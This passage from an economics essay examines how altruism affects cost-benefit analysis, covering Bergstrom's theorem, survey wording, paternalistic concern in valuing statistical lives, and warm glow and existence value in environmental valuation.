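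The theorem also assumes that people are pure altruists and that, when outcomes are measured in private utilities, a mixture of two outcomes never gives anyone lower social utility than both of them. Private utilities must be concave, so that the average of two bundles of goods gives at least the average of their utilities. The cost of public goods must be convex, so that the average of two amounts costs no more than the average of their costs.

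The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a town has a 10-hectare park that fails the test, so that the last bit of park is privately worth less to people than it costs. The town could give up a hectare and refund each person slightly more than the loss is worth to them. Everyone's private utility would rise, and so would everyone's social utility.

Now suppose that enlarging the park to 12 hectares, with some way of sharing the cost, would also please everyone. Combining two thirds of the 9-hectare plan with one third of the 12-hectare plan, and mixing each person's private consumption in the same proportions, gives a park of 6 + 4 = 10 hectares, its current size. The town can afford this mixture because costs are convex, and everyone prefers it to the status quo because of the assumptions about preferences. But it differs from the status quo only in how money is distributed, so a redistribution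 alone would have been a Pareto improvement. That contradicts the assumption that the start was distributionally efficient, so enlarging a park that fails the test can't please everyone.

The argument shows how private values can limit what altruists would agree to, even though altruists will sometimes accept private losses. It establishes only that Pareto improvements in opposite directions can't both be available when no redistribution would be a Pareto improvement. It doesn't show that every Pareto improvement raises everyone's private utility.

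Sam's ramps show how this test differs from the one for whole projects. Suppose the town built the ramps in a hundred equal stages, each adding 0.5 per cent to the original value of his money. The first stage would be worth about 50 cents a week to Sam and cost 40 cents, so by the marginal test the town should build more ramps. The full set is worth only $33.33 to him because he would pay for it with the same money that the ramps make more useful.

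The assumptions about shape matter most for all-or-nothing projects. Half a bridge is worth much less than the average of no bridge and a whole one, so a test of small changes is little help in deciding whether to build one. For such projects a government has only the whole-project test. It can trust the result if a project passes, but the test may also reject projects that are worth building.

Bergstrom's 2004 working paper abstract offered only "a partial answer" to the question of which values to add up. In the 2006 abstract, he stated more firmly that private valuations are appropriate if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. The theorems fit the 2004 wording better.

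### What a survey should ask

Governments often estimate what a public good is worth by asking people, and whether concern for others distorts the total depends on how the question is worded. Bergstrom imagines a naive analyst who asks Alice and Bob separately how much they would pay to have the larger apartment. Each says $150, so the analyst recommends the move at any rent up to $300. But Alice assumes that Bob gets his lounge for free, and Bob assumes that Alice gets her study for free, and these assumptions can't both be true.

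The analyst could instead ask each of them the most they would pay if the two split the rent equally. Each would then consider the other's rent as well as the other's room, and both would say $100. This works because Alice and Bob are in the same position. In a group whose members are in different positions, Bergstrom notes, the analyst wouldn't know which division of the cost to propose and might have to ask about many.

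Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, give an example of what can go wrong when people differ in their benefits and tax shares. Three people would get private benefits of £300, £200 and £100 from a project, and would pay 20, 30 and 50 per cent of its cost. Each gives the others' private utilities a weight of 0.2. If each states the most they would pay under these tax shares, taking the others' costs into account, they state about £200, £191 and £167. The person with the most to gain states £100 less than their own benefit because the others would pay more than they gain, while the person with the least to gain states only £67 more than theirs. The total is £558, so the project would be rejected at a cost of £580 even though its private benefits come to £600.

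Beeson and colleagues would ask people to answer as if they were equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Everyone then says £200, and the total is £600 again. In general they prefer this approach to adding up private values, but they judge a project good if its total gains in social utility exceed its total losses. That standard gives extra weight to people whom others care about, whereas Bergstrom asks whether everyone could gain.

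Johansson (1994), in *Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, proposed a question that avoids choosing a division of the cost. It asks people for the most they would pay, for whatever reasons they have, on the assumption that everyone else pays just enough to stay at their initial level of utility. For Alice, this means that Bob pays the full $100 that his lounge is worth to him, so his private utility is the same with the apartment as without it. The most she would pay is the w that solves

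v(Alice, with the study and w less money) + ½ v(Bob) = v(Alice, as now) + ½ v(Bob).

The terms for Bob cancel, however much she cares about him, so she answers $100. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, show that this works for projects of any size and with a proportional or progressive income tax.

An advantage of Johansson's question is that respondents don't have to suppress any motive. With the imagined payments, the project leaves other people no better or worse off, so pure altruism doesn't affect the answer. Other reasons for paying, such as wanting a species to survive, still do. However, respondents must imagine a tax that charges each person exactly what the project is worth to them. No real tax does this, and respondents may keep thinking about the taxes they know.

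Bergstrom's own, simpler proposal is to ask people what they would pay for the benefits they themselves would get, ignoring benefits to others. For a test of small changes, he would ask about a small increase in the public good and have people ignore both benefits and costs to others. Alice can easily answer this question about her study. It is also a natural question about a car safety device that protects only the driver, which researchers have asked about in surveys.

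Bergstrom discusses a typical survey question about the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the population of the whooping crane, a rare North American bird, by ten per cent. People might answer with what they would pay if the increase depended on them alone, or with the largest tax rise they would accept for themselves and people like them. Bergstrom expects strong altruists to give a much larger figure on the first reading, but argues that cost-benefit analysis needs the answer to the second. Economists such as Paul Milgrom and Michael Hanemann have disagreed about whether values of this kind that rest on sympathy should be included in the total.

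People asked in a survey to name any sum they like may also exaggerate or understate it to influence the result. Many economists therefore prefer to name a price and ask for a yes or no, as in a referendum, because under suitable conditions people then do best by answering truthfully. But this usually implies that everyone would pay the same price, so a pure altruist has to consider whether that price is a good deal for everyone else.

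Johansson and Kriström work out the effect for two people who each have an income of 20,000 after tax, and a one per cent increase in a public good. The altruist's private value is about 198. If the other person values the change at about 394, the altruist will vote yes at prices up to about 264, a third more than the private value, because the other person would pay less than the change is worth to them. If the other person cares more about money and values the change at only about 132, the altruist will vote yes only up to about 159, a fifth less than the private value. Altruism can therefore bias the total in either direction.

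People behave this way when real money is at stake. Messer, Platt and colleagues (2006), in *Ecosystem Values and Surface Water Protection*, told members of small groups how much each of them would receive from a programme, and asked each for the highest price at which they would vote for it. They then drew a price at random. If a majority had named at least that price, the programme went ahead and everyone paid. When all the members stood to gain the same amount, their bids matched their payoffs. When the gains were unequal, those who would gain most bid less than their payoffs and those who would gain least bid more. Pure altruism predicts this pattern, although a sense of fairness could also produce it. In a related experiment on insurance against financial loss, concern for others led some people to offer less to insure the whole group than to insure themselves alone.

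These subjects could see exactly what everyone would gain and pay. In an ordinary survey people have to guess, and an analyst who doesn't know their guesses can't correct for them. Johansson and Kriström suggest asking one group of respondents whether they would pay a given price for their private benefits alone, and another group whether they would pay a given price for everything they value about the project. Follow-up questions about motives would identify the pure altruists in the second group, and the analyst would replace their answers with estimates from the first group. The method depends on people being able to explain why they would pay, which is harder than answering yes or no.

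## Paternalistic altruism and the value of other people's safety

Bergstrom's result holds for Alice and Bob because each minds the other's payment exactly as much as they value the other's gain. Suppose instead that Alice is a paternalist who wants Bob to have a lounge because she thinks he works too hard, but doesn't care what he pays for it. If Bob feels the same way about her study, they could both gain from the larger apartment at any extra rent up to $300 a month, the figure that was a mistake when they were pure altruists.

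Economists have mostly discussed paternalistic altruism in connection with public safety. Many people would be glad to hear that a stranger's drive to work had become safer, but less glad to hear that the stranger had a little more money. If so, a government that counts only what people would pay for their own safety may be spending too little on safety.

### The balance between benefits and payments

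Suppose that N people are considering a project. Person i would get a private benefit worth Bᵢ and pay cᵢ. Everyone gives each other person's benefit a weight of a and each other person's payment a weight of b, compared with a weight of 1 for their own. Person i's social utility then changes by

Bᵢ − cᵢ + a × (everyone else's benefits) − b × (everyone else's payments).

Now add up these changes for all N people. Each benefit appears once with a weight of 1 and N − 1 times with a weight of a. Each payment appears once with a weight of 1 and N − 1 times with a weight of b. If B is the sum of the private benefits and C is the total cost, the changes add up to

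(1 + (N − 1)a)B − (1 + (N − 1)b)C.

If this total is negative, somebody must lose, however the group divides the cost. If it is positive and b is less than 1, the group can divide the cost so that everyone gains. Moving a dollar of the cost from Alice to Bob raises her social utility by 1 − b and lowers his by the same amount, so the group can share out the total gain as it likes. The break-even cost is therefore

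C = B × (1 + (N − 1)a) / (1 + (N − 1)b).

For Alice and Bob, N is 2, B is $200 and a is 0.5. The highest rent at which they could both gain then depends on how much each minds the other's payment.

| Weight on the other's payment (b) | Break-even rent |
|---|---|
| 0 | $300 |
| 0.25 | $240 |
| 0.5 | $200 |
| 0.8 | $167 |

When a and b are equal, the fraction is 1 and only private benefits matter, as Bergstrom found. In the last row, Alice and Bob care more about each other's money than about each other's rooms, so they should turn down an apartment at $180, although two selfish flatmates could agree to rent it.

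In a large group, the fraction is close to a/b unless a and b are tiny. If b is zero, the fraction grows with the size of the group. For example, if each of a town's 100,001 residents gives every other resident's safety a weight of 0.0001 and the others' money no weight, the break-even cost of a safety measure is 11 times its private benefits. If they give the others' money a weight of 0.00005, the break-even cost is about 1.8 times the private benefits.

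If people in the Greensboro survey were thinking only of the benefits, the fivefold difference in their answers corresponds to the top of the fraction. A government should then multiply private values by five if people don't care what others pay, by about 1.7 if they care half as much about others' payments as about others' safety, and by one if they care equally about both.

### Jones-Lee on the value of a statistical life

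Analysts usually measure the benefits of public safety with the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Brady (2008), in *The Value of Human Life*, gives an example from a survey in which people would pay about $1,589 to reduce their risk of dying by 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. Two thousand such people would together pay about $3.2 million, and the reduction would save one of their lives on average. The life is called statistical because nobody knows in advance who will be saved.

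Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, showed that a utilitarian planner should add to this figure the full amount people would pay for one another's safety if and only if their altruism is exclusively safety-focused. In that case, b in the formula is zero, because these people don't mind what others pay.

Jones-Lee's "if and only if" condition is about when to include the *full* amount, so it is consistent with the intermediate values in Bergstrom's summary of Jones-Lee's work. If people care somewhat about others' money but more about their safety (a > b > 0), the right value is higher than the private one but lower than it would be if people ignored one another's payments.

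*Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of concern. Its multiplier for concern within families, which Long sets out in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), depends on how much people value their relatives' survival and wealth, and on how many relatives they have. The multiplier is above 1 if concern for survival is relatively stronger, below 1 if concern for wealth is, and 1 for pure altruists.

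Paternalism alone does not justify a higher figure. Andersson and Lindberg (2008), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, note that Jones-Lee also proved Bergstrom's result for pure paternalists, who care about other people's safety and wealth but ignore their preferences. Suppose, for example, that a new crossing would reduce Clara's and Dan's risks equally. Clara is cautious and would pay $80 for her own reduction, while Dan would pay only $20 for his. Each gives the other person half weight, but uses their own standards to judge the other's safety.

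Clara therefore values the crossing at $80 for herself and half of $80 for Dan, which makes $120. Dan values it at $20 for himself and half of $20 for Clara, which makes $30. Their total is $150. But each also minds the other's payment half as much as their own, so a cost of C counts as 1.5C, and the break-even cost is $100. This equals the sum of their private values because Clara's overestimate of what the crossing is worth to Dan cancels out his underestimate of what it is worth to her. A higher figure is justified only if people typically give safety more weight relative to money when both are someone else's.

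Even then, the right adjustment depends on how people respond to public protection. Dickie (2018), in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life*, considers people who can also protect themselves. Suppose a council cleans up the water supply and a resident stops buying filters, so his risk stays the same and he has more money. A neighbour who cares only about his safety gains nothing. Dickie finds that if public and private protection are perfect substitutes in this way, the analyst should leave out what people would pay for each other's safety, even if their altruism concerns only safety. If the two work only in combination, the analyst should include the full amount. According to Dickie, the evidence points to imperfect substitution, which would mean including part of that amount.

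### Patches, vouchers and lottery tickets

Letting people choose between giving money and giving something healthy can show whether they respect the recipient's priorities. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate either money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for the patches, but less than their market price, and so would have preferred money to patches that cost the same. A pure altruist would therefore give money.

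Most donors did the opposite. When one group could give only money and another only patches, the patch group gave 40 per cent more on average. When people could give both, more than 90 per cent of the donations were patches. Jacobsson and colleagues found the same pattern in three further experiments, in which they changed the framing, used food stamps instead of money, or used exercise instead of patches.

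These results are striking, but smokers are unusual recipients because many would like to stop. A donor might reasonably think that patches would serve a patient's considered wishes better than cash, which could be spent on cigarettes. Donors may therefore prefer patches partly because of what they think the patient really wants.

Andersson and Lindberg tested the same idea with road safety. In 1998 they sent questionnaires to 1,950 people aged 18 to 76 in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55 per cent replied. Four of the five groups read about an imaginary device that would protect its user from any risk of death or severe injury in the city's traffic. Two of these groups were asked whether they would rent one for a relative or friend, at a yearly price of between 200 and 20,000 kronor (about $25 to $2,500). Between 19 and 24 per cent of them said they would.

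Andersson and Lindberg then asked the people who had said yes whether they would instead pay the same price for a voucher, which the relative could use to rent the device or spend on something else. A pure altruist should be happy to buy the voucher, since it gives the relative more choice. Only 14 to 18 per cent of those who would rent the device would also buy the voucher, or 2.7 to 4.3 per cent of everyone in the two groups.

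Andersson and Lindberg take this to imply that people are safety-focused altruists and that cost-benefit analysis can't ignore their concern. The answers suggest that people give a relative's safety more weight than the relative would. But refusing the voucher doesn't show that someone is indifferent to the relative's money. A woman who gives her brother's safety a weight of 0.5 and his money a weight of 0.4 might still prefer to give him the device. If he gave her safety and money the same weights, their concern would add only about 7 per cent to the value of a measure that protected them both, since 1.5/1.4 is about 1.07. If they didn't care about each other's money, it would add 50 per cent. Some people may have refused simply because a voucher seemed an odd present.

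Calculating the adjustment requires measuring both weights. Long tried to do this with a survey, analyzing responses from 496 Americans. Each respondent divided ten medical or safety products between themselves and another person, who ranged from a close relative to a foreign stranger. Each product would reduce its user's risk of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 1,000. Respondents also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.3 products and 2.8 tickets.

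Long converts each answer into a weight by dividing the number of items given away by the number kept. The average answers give a value of about 0.77 for a and 0.38 for b, so people care roughly twice as much about others' safety as about their money. Long then simulated a population of relatives, friends, colleagues and strangers, and estimated the ratio of a to b at about 2.2 overall and 3.0 for policies that protect children under five.

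Converting the answers into weights is questionable. If each further product were worth as much as the last, anyone who gave other people less weight than themselves would keep all ten. People who divided the products almost equally may have been following a rule of fair sharing, which they may think applies more to medicine than to lottery tickets. In that case, the ratio of 2.2 partly reflects views about fairness rather than how people would trade their own safety or money against someone else's.

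Long also tried to calculate the multiplier directly from the whole network of relationships. The median of 25 simulations was 7.3, but six were negative. A negative multiplier would mean that a group of people who all care about each other would pay for someone to die. Long calls this nonsensical and puts more trust in the simple ratio. His later paper, *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation*, concludes that standard values of a statistical life are too low by a factor of two to three, and that the adjustment should be largest for policies that affect children's risk of death.

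Some further evidence supports treating children differently. Long and Krause (2017), in *Altruism by age and social proximity*, combined the first survey with another of 1,144 people, which they designed to find the point at which someone switches from keeping a benefit to giving it away. People cared more about young children's health than adults' health, but more about adults' wealth than children's. However, differences between respondents accounted for four-fifths of the variation that Long and Krause could explain, and the situations respondents considered accounted for the rest. Any single multiplier therefore averages over people with very different attitudes.

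### The values that governments use

Doubling the value of a statistical life would greatly affect policy. Conversable Economist's *Value of a statistical life VSL time for an update* (2023) cites a study of the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, in which 80 per cent of the benefits came from lower risks of death. Doubling the value of a statistical life would therefore raise the total benefits by 80 per cent.

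Even a much smaller adjustment could matter. Brady reports that Jones-Lee thought allowing for altruism would raise the value by 10 to 40 per cent. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using $6.1 million when Brady wrote, so the adjusted value would be between $6.7 million and $8.5 million. Brady reworked two of the agency's analyses with this adjustment and argues that it can change which programmes are worth their cost. But the range was a theoretical estimate because, as Long points out, there were no data, according to Jones-Lee, on how people's concern for relatives' safety varies with their concern for relatives' wealth.

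The values that US agencies place on safety come mainly from evidence about people's own risks. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* starts from an average of $11.4 million in 2021 prices, taken from studies of the extra wages workers require for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely on the same body of studies to assess regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure depends on older evidence, and Conversable Economist reports that in 2023 the agency still used 22 studies from 1974 to 1991.

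Brady gives the example of elephant handlers at Philadelphia Zoo, who received an extra $1,000 a year because of the danger. A handler who accepts this premium may be thinking of her children as well as herself. But the premium can't include what her friends, or strangers who read about the zoo, would pay to make her safer.

British values have a similar basis. In the late 1990s, researchers working for the government asked people what they would pay for a quick cure for an injury of their own, and what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full recovery. They combined the answers into a value of about £1 million for preventing a death, close to the £902,500 that transport officials already used. Officials have since raised their figure with prices, to about £2 million by the early 2020s.

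An adjustment for altruism would also create a difficulty for governments that want to value everyone's life equally. Long notes that the US Office of Management and Budget has advised agencies not to adjust the value of a life for age. If people care most about children's safety, a separate multiplier for each policy would reintroduce an age adjustment. A single multiplier for everyone would avoid this but would not match the altruistic concern that is supposed to justify it.

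### Private devices and public roads

A safety-focused altruist should be willing to pay more for a programme that protects everyone than for a device that gives only them the same protection. Yet surveys about road safety usually find the reverse. In Örebro, people asked about renting such a device for themselves said they would pay about 3,200 or 4,700 kronor a year on average, depending on the statistical method. Those asked about a public programme that would remove the same risks for the whole city would pay 33 to 57 per cent as much. Brady cites a review of 96 estimates that also found higher values for private safety.

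Brady argues that such results, taken literally, would imply that people are misanthropes who benefit when others are in more danger. This doesn't follow, because a pure altruist also offers less for a programme that she expects to cost other people more than it is worth to them, as in Johansson and Kriström's example.

*The value of mortality risk reductions* (Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen, 2016) tested this explanation with an online survey of 1,200 people in Denmark. Respondents chose between pairs of road safety initiatives with different costs and effects, and could also choose neither. One group considered tax-funded initiatives. A second group had the same choices, but was also told that everyone else would pay exactly what the initiative was worth to them. Johansson proposed this condition to remove pure altruism from people's answers.

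The first group valued an annual reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000 at about 970 kroner a year, and the second group at about 1,310. The extra information raised the value by 35 to 40 per cent, depending on the statistical model. If people had been exclusively safety-focused, the information should have made no difference, because they would not have minded what others paid. The result is evidence that b is greater than zero.

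A third group predicted which option most Danes would choose. Their predictions implied a value of about 470 kroner, half of what people in the first group would pay. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues conclude that people wrongly think others care less about safety, and lower their own bids to avoid forcing others to pay too much. If so, the standard question understates the value of public safety. But people may instead exaggerate their own willingness to pay in a survey and judge others more accurately. The low response rate, 17 per cent, adds to the uncertainty.

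Concern about other people's taxes is probably not the whole explanation. A private device and a public road programme are different goods, and safer roads can mean slower journeys. Some people don't trust the government to spend the money well, or expect others to avoid contributing. People may also get a warm glow from giving something to a particular person but not from paying a tax. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing road measures that would hardly affect people's journeys. In their comparison, people valued private safety about a quarter more than public safety, but the difference was not statistically significant.

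Surveys of this kind can also be too crude to detect concern for others. In the early 1980s, Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked a national sample in Britain what they would pay for a car safety feature that halved the driver's risk of death, and for one that halved the risk for both the driver and any passengers. The median difference between the two answers was zero, although many of the passengers would have been members of the respondent's family. Most drivers presumably placed some value on their passengers' lives. Many of the same people also gave identical answers for a large and a small reduction in the driver's own risk, so they probably did not consider closely how much safety was on offer. Similarly, respondents to the Örebro survey would pay no more to protect a whole household than to protect one child.

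Some studies outside road safety find that people value public protection more than private protection. Brady describes a survey of 700 households by Jorge Araña and Carmelo León, who asked one group about a flu vaccine for themselves and another about a public campaign against flu. Both would reduce the risk of catching flu by the same amount, and the campaign would go ahead only if everyone agreed to pay. People were willing to pay 14 to 24 per cent more for the campaign. This is consistent with safety-focused altruism, but also with pure altruism among people who expect the campaign to be worth more to others than those others would have to pay.

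Finkel and Johnson's more basic objection to these methods is that regulators take how people say they would trade small sums of money against tiny risks to themselves, and apply it to decisions in which a society spends tens of millions of dollars or more to prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths. Decision Research's *Estimating the Net Benefits of Environmental, Public Health and Safety Regulations* describes two large survey experiments in which respondents judge regulations that would cost the whole population billions of dollars and save thousands of people at random. The researchers also try to separate respondents' concern for other people's overall benefit from a wish for them to live longer even if those people would prefer lower costs and more risk. Respondents to such questions consider everyone's costs and safety together, so they are less likely to make the mistake of the analyst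 who counted concern for others only in the benefits.

### Safety that people would not buy for themselves

If people care more about each other's safety than about each other's money, a government that acts on this concern can leave everyone worse off in their own lives. Similarly, if Alice and Bob don't mind what the other pays, they will both agree to rent the larger apartment for an extra $280. Each then pays $140 for a room they value at $100, and accepts the $40 loss because they value the other's room at $50.

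The losses can be much greater in a larger group. Suppose that 101 neighbours could each have a safety device worth $10 to them. If each gives the others' safety a weight of 0.1 and ignores what the others pay, they would all support a plan that charged everyone $109, because each would value their own safety at $10 and the others' at $100. Counting only their own safety and payment, however, each would lose $99.

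The neighbours could defend the plan by saying that they all prefer it and asking why an economist should overrule them. This is a serious argument if their satisfaction at each other's safety is part of how well their own lives go. If it isn't, each of them pays $109 for something worth $10 to them, and they agree to the plan only because nobody minds what the others pay. Sunstein (2013) argues in *The value of a statistical life* that when people must pay for their own protection, forcing them to buy more than they think is in their interests hardly helps them. He thinks that respect for people's welfare and autonomy both support using their own willingness to pay in such cases.

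Sunstein's argument doesn't apply when someone else pays. The smoker who received free nicotine patches was better off than with nothing, but worse off than with the same amount in cash. The donors also got what they wanted, so there was no reason to stop them. But their choices don't show that they would have taxed the smoker to buy the patches. People may feel free to decide what to give, and still think that recipients should decide how to spend their own money. Experiments with gifts are therefore better evidence for subsidising other people's safety than for making them pay for more of it.

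A paternalist might reply that people are poor judges of small risks, and there is good evidence that they are. The British survey from the early 1980s asked respondents to choose between cutting a risk of death from 2 to 1 in 100,000 and cutting one from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second option prevents five times as many deaths, but 47 per cent of people gave the wrong answer. Someone who misunderstands risks this badly might well pay too little for their own safety.

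However, the neighbours whose concern is supposed to correct the mistake are just as likely to make it. The amount they would pay also depends on how much they care about the person, and has no clear connection with how much that person undervalues their own safety. The correction would be large for someone with many friends and zero for someone with none. It would be better to explain the risks clearly and ask people again what they would pay, or to estimate what they would pay if they understood the risks.

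People who restrict others' choices may not be trying to correct mistakes. In an experiment reported in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some participants decided which payments, due at different times, others could choose from. They often removed the earlier payments, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed that removing them helped the people choosing. They acted as if they wanted others' choices to match their own ideals, and did not mainly remove options they wished they could resist themselves. The experiment was about patience rather than safety, but participants' decisions also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

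The case for counting people's concern about someone else's safety is stronger when they would suffer from that person's death. If a man rides a motorcycle without a helmet, his daughter may think he is being foolish, but she would also mind his death in Ng's sense, and she might depend on his income. An analyst can count these losses without overriding the man's judgement about what is good for him. The losses also give his daughter a reason to care more about his safety than about his money. Most strangers who would like him to wear a helmet have no comparable stake.

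Suicide prevention is a hard case for anyone who wants to respect other people's preferences. Vimefall and colleagues point out that paying for it means paying to stop another person from taking a certain action. If the only preference that counted were the one a person acts on in a crisis, preventing a suicide would not benefit that person. But someone in despair may want something very different from what they would want after treatment or a few months later, and a friend who intervenes may be respecting those more settled wishes. The same could be true of someone who gives nicotine patches to a smoker who hopes to stop. It is much less likely to be true of a stranger who wants an experienced climber to give up climbing, when the climber understands the danger and has thought carefully about whether to accept it.

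## Warm glow, existence value and moral conviction

When Alice offers to pay towards Bob's room, or a donor buys patches for a smoker, another person gains and can say what the gain is worth to him. A woman who sends $50 to a fund for bald eagles may have no such person in mind. She might enjoy giving, a satisfaction economists call warm glow. She might be glad that eagles still live in the mountains, although she never expects to see one. The value she places on their being there, apart from any use people make of them, is called existence value. Or she might think that people have a duty to repair the harm they did to eagles, and give without expecting to feel any better, which Sen would call commitment.

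Warm glow is part of the woman's own welfare because it is a pleasant feeling she gets from giving. Commitment is part of her welfare only if Heathwood is right that every satisfied desire makes a person's life better. Existence value can be part of her welfare or separate from it. If reading that the eagles have bred makes her happier, her welfare has gone up. But if she would want them to survive even if she could never find out whether they had, at least part of her $50 is for something other than her own welfare.

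### The pleasure of giving

The economist James Andreoni used warm glow in 1989 to explain why people go on giving to causes that the government also funds. The accepted theory predicted that public spending would completely replace private gifts, and it didn't. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, isolates the effect with a thought experiment. Suppose that when the woman gives $50, another donor gives $50 less. The eagles get nothing extra, so any benefit to her must come from being the one who gave. Write V(Y, G | g) for the utility of someone with income Y who gives g herself when everyone's gifts add up to G. Her warm glow is then worth the C that solves

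V(Y − C, G | g) = V(Y, G | 0).

G is the same on both sides, so C is positive only if she gains from the giving itself.

In 1993 a panel advising the US government, which included Kenneth Arrow, recommended that surveys about the value of nature try to exclude warm glow. Bishop thinks they should include it, because a benefit that comes from one's own generosity is still real. That seems right, but the benefit depends on how people pay. In the only experiment on taxes he knows of, people got no warm glow from paying them. If a survey measures what people would donate and the government then funds the project from taxes, the survey's estimate may include a pleasure that nobody will have. And if the woman would otherwise have given her $50 to a hospice and felt just as good about it, the eagle fund adds nothing to her warm glow.

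Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suspected that warm glow accounts for much of what people say in these surveys. They asked one group in Vancouver what they would pay for a long list of environmental services. They asked a second group about only one item on the list, preparing for disasters, and a third about only one part of that item, rescue equipment and staff. The average answers were $136, $152 and $123. Yet when the first group divided up its $136, only $14 went to rescue equipment and staff. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, and that almost any good cause would provide it.

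Bishop doubts this explanation, because people are also inconsistent about private goods. In experiments where people spent real money on restaurant vouchers, or on orange juice and pens, the value they placed on an item depended on whether it was part of a larger bundle. In one of these experiments the inconsistency disappeared when the goods went to charity, which is the reverse of what Kahneman and Knetsch would expect. Bishop also distinguishes warm glow from the good feeling of naming a large sum that one will never have to pay. Even if respondents enjoy this, the pleasure comes from answering the survey, whether or not the government protects anything.

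### Cranes and bird-watchers

John Krutilla, who introduced the idea of existence value in 1967, observed that some people are pleased that wilderness remains even though they would hate to be in it. Carson (2012) notes in *Contingent Valuation* that people may give something up to protect a place that they will never visit, and that perhaps no one else will either.

Bergstrom's argument for ignoring concern for others doesn't apply to people who would pay for the sake of an animal such as the whooping crane. The argument works because a pure altruist who values Bob's gain also minds Bob's share of the cost. A whooping crane pays no share of the cost, so nothing offsets what people would pay for its sake.

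Suppose Alice and Bob, who still give each other half weight, would each pay $30 a year to know that the cranes survive. If they split the cost of a crane programme equally, both gain as long as it costs less than $60 a year, the sum of what they would each pay. Their concern for the cranes counts in full, but their concern for each other does not affect this threshold, as with the apartment. In Bergstrom's model, the cranes are a public good that both enjoy.

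The result is different if Alice doesn't care about cranes and wants the programme only because Bob loves watching them. Her utility is then U(Y_A, U_B(Y_B, R)), where Y_A and Y_B are their incomes and R is the number of cranes. Both the cranes and the tax Bob pays for them affect her only through his utility. Alice and Bob can both gain only if the programme costs less than Bob's own $30. An analyst who added the $15 that Alice would pay for his pleasure would repeat the mistake about the apartment.

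In 1987, Bruce Madariaga and Kenneth McConnell contrasted this kind of altruist with a paternalistic one, who is satisfied if Bob goes to see the cranes whether or not he enjoys it. The paternalist's concern need not cancel, for the same reason that safety-focused altruism need not. In *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?* (1997), McConnell modelled three types of altruism and found conflicting implications for cost-benefit analysis, depending on whether the altruist is paternalistic. An analyst using a figure for existence value therefore needs to know whether people were thinking of the birds or of the bird-watchers. Bishop thinks it is usually the birds, because he finds it implausible that people who pay to improve the environment are concerned with their neighbours' overall welfare.

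A planner might also count the cranes' own welfare directly. Ng's objection would then apply again, because adding people's concern for cranes would give extra weight to animals that people happen to like, at the expense of unpopular ones such as slugs. But most cost-benefit analyses leave out animals' own welfare, so animals' interests enter the total only through what people would pay on their behalf. *Costs Benefits Rules when Nature Counts* examines what happens if human wellbeing is not the only thing that matters in itself. In several of the cases it analyses, Samuelson's condition, which uses only people's willingness to pay, still gives the right amount of environmental quality.

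### Milgrom and Hanemann

These questions became urgent after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989, because damages for harm to nature could depend on how much people who would never go there said it was worth to them. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), Milgrom argued that only private values should count. His chapter appeared in a volume that grew out of work for Exxon, though that is no reason to think the argument wrong. Hanemann replied that altruistic motives are as legitimate as any others. Carson and Hanemann take the same approach in their survey of the field, where a person's utility function and the amount she would pay both reflect how much she cares about an environmental good, whatever her reason.

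Hanemann is right that altruism is a good motive, but that doesn't settle what to add up, as Alice's wish for Bob to have a lounge showed. Milgrom's rule excludes less than it might seem to. A woman's own pleasure in the existence of eagles is as private as her pleasure in a song, so both economists could count it. It is harder to decide how to treat the money that people would pay out of commitment.

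### Who pays for eagles, and why

In 1989 Thomas Stevens and his colleagues sent surveys to 1,500 New England households about paying to protect or manage bald eagles, wild turkeys or coyotes. Of those who replied, 79 per cent agreed that all species have a right to live, regardless of any benefit or harm to people. Yet about two thirds of the payment offers in the analysis were zero.

Few of these people thought the animals were worthless. Only 10 per cent of the answers were zeros for that reason, while 26 per cent came from people who cited their income or other commitments, and 32 per cent were protests, for instance from people who refused to put a dollar value on wildlife. Those who protested on ethical or similar grounds had given an average of $23 to wildlife causes in the previous year, compared with $1.67 for people who said the species was worth nothing to them. An analyst who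 records every refusal as a zero will therefore treat some people who care about wildlife as if they didn't.

In 1992 Stevens went back to the people he had asked about eagles, and 85 of them explained why they would pay. His paper, in the collection *Benefits and Costs in Natural Resource Planning* (Rettig 1992), divides up the money they offered according to their main reason. The average offer was $23.45, so the shares come to these amounts per person:

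| Main reason for paying | Share of the money | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in knowing that eagles would continue to exist | 40% | $9.38 |
| A duty to do one's share to protect wildlife | 40% | $9.38 |
| Pleasure in contributing to a good cause | 12% | $2.81 |
| Other reasons | 8% | $1.88 |

Someone who wanted to count only gains in people's own welfare would include the first amount and perhaps the third, for a total of about $12, or half of what people offered. But the division is rough, because respondents had to choose one main reason, and a person who pays out of duty may well enjoy the eagles too.

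Stevens also asked what people had considered when deciding how much to pay. Only 11 per cent put doing their "fair share" first, but they offered 34 per cent of the money. This group was about nine people offering roughly $70 each, so a few different respondents could have changed the result considerably.

A fair share is an odd measure of benefit because it depends on what the project costs. Suppose 500,000 households hear that an eagle programme would cost $10 million, and each offers a fair share of $20. Their offers add up to exactly the cost. If the programme cost twice as much, they would each offer $40, and the total would match again. Comparing the total with the cost can't show whether the programme is worth having, because the households based their offers on the cost.

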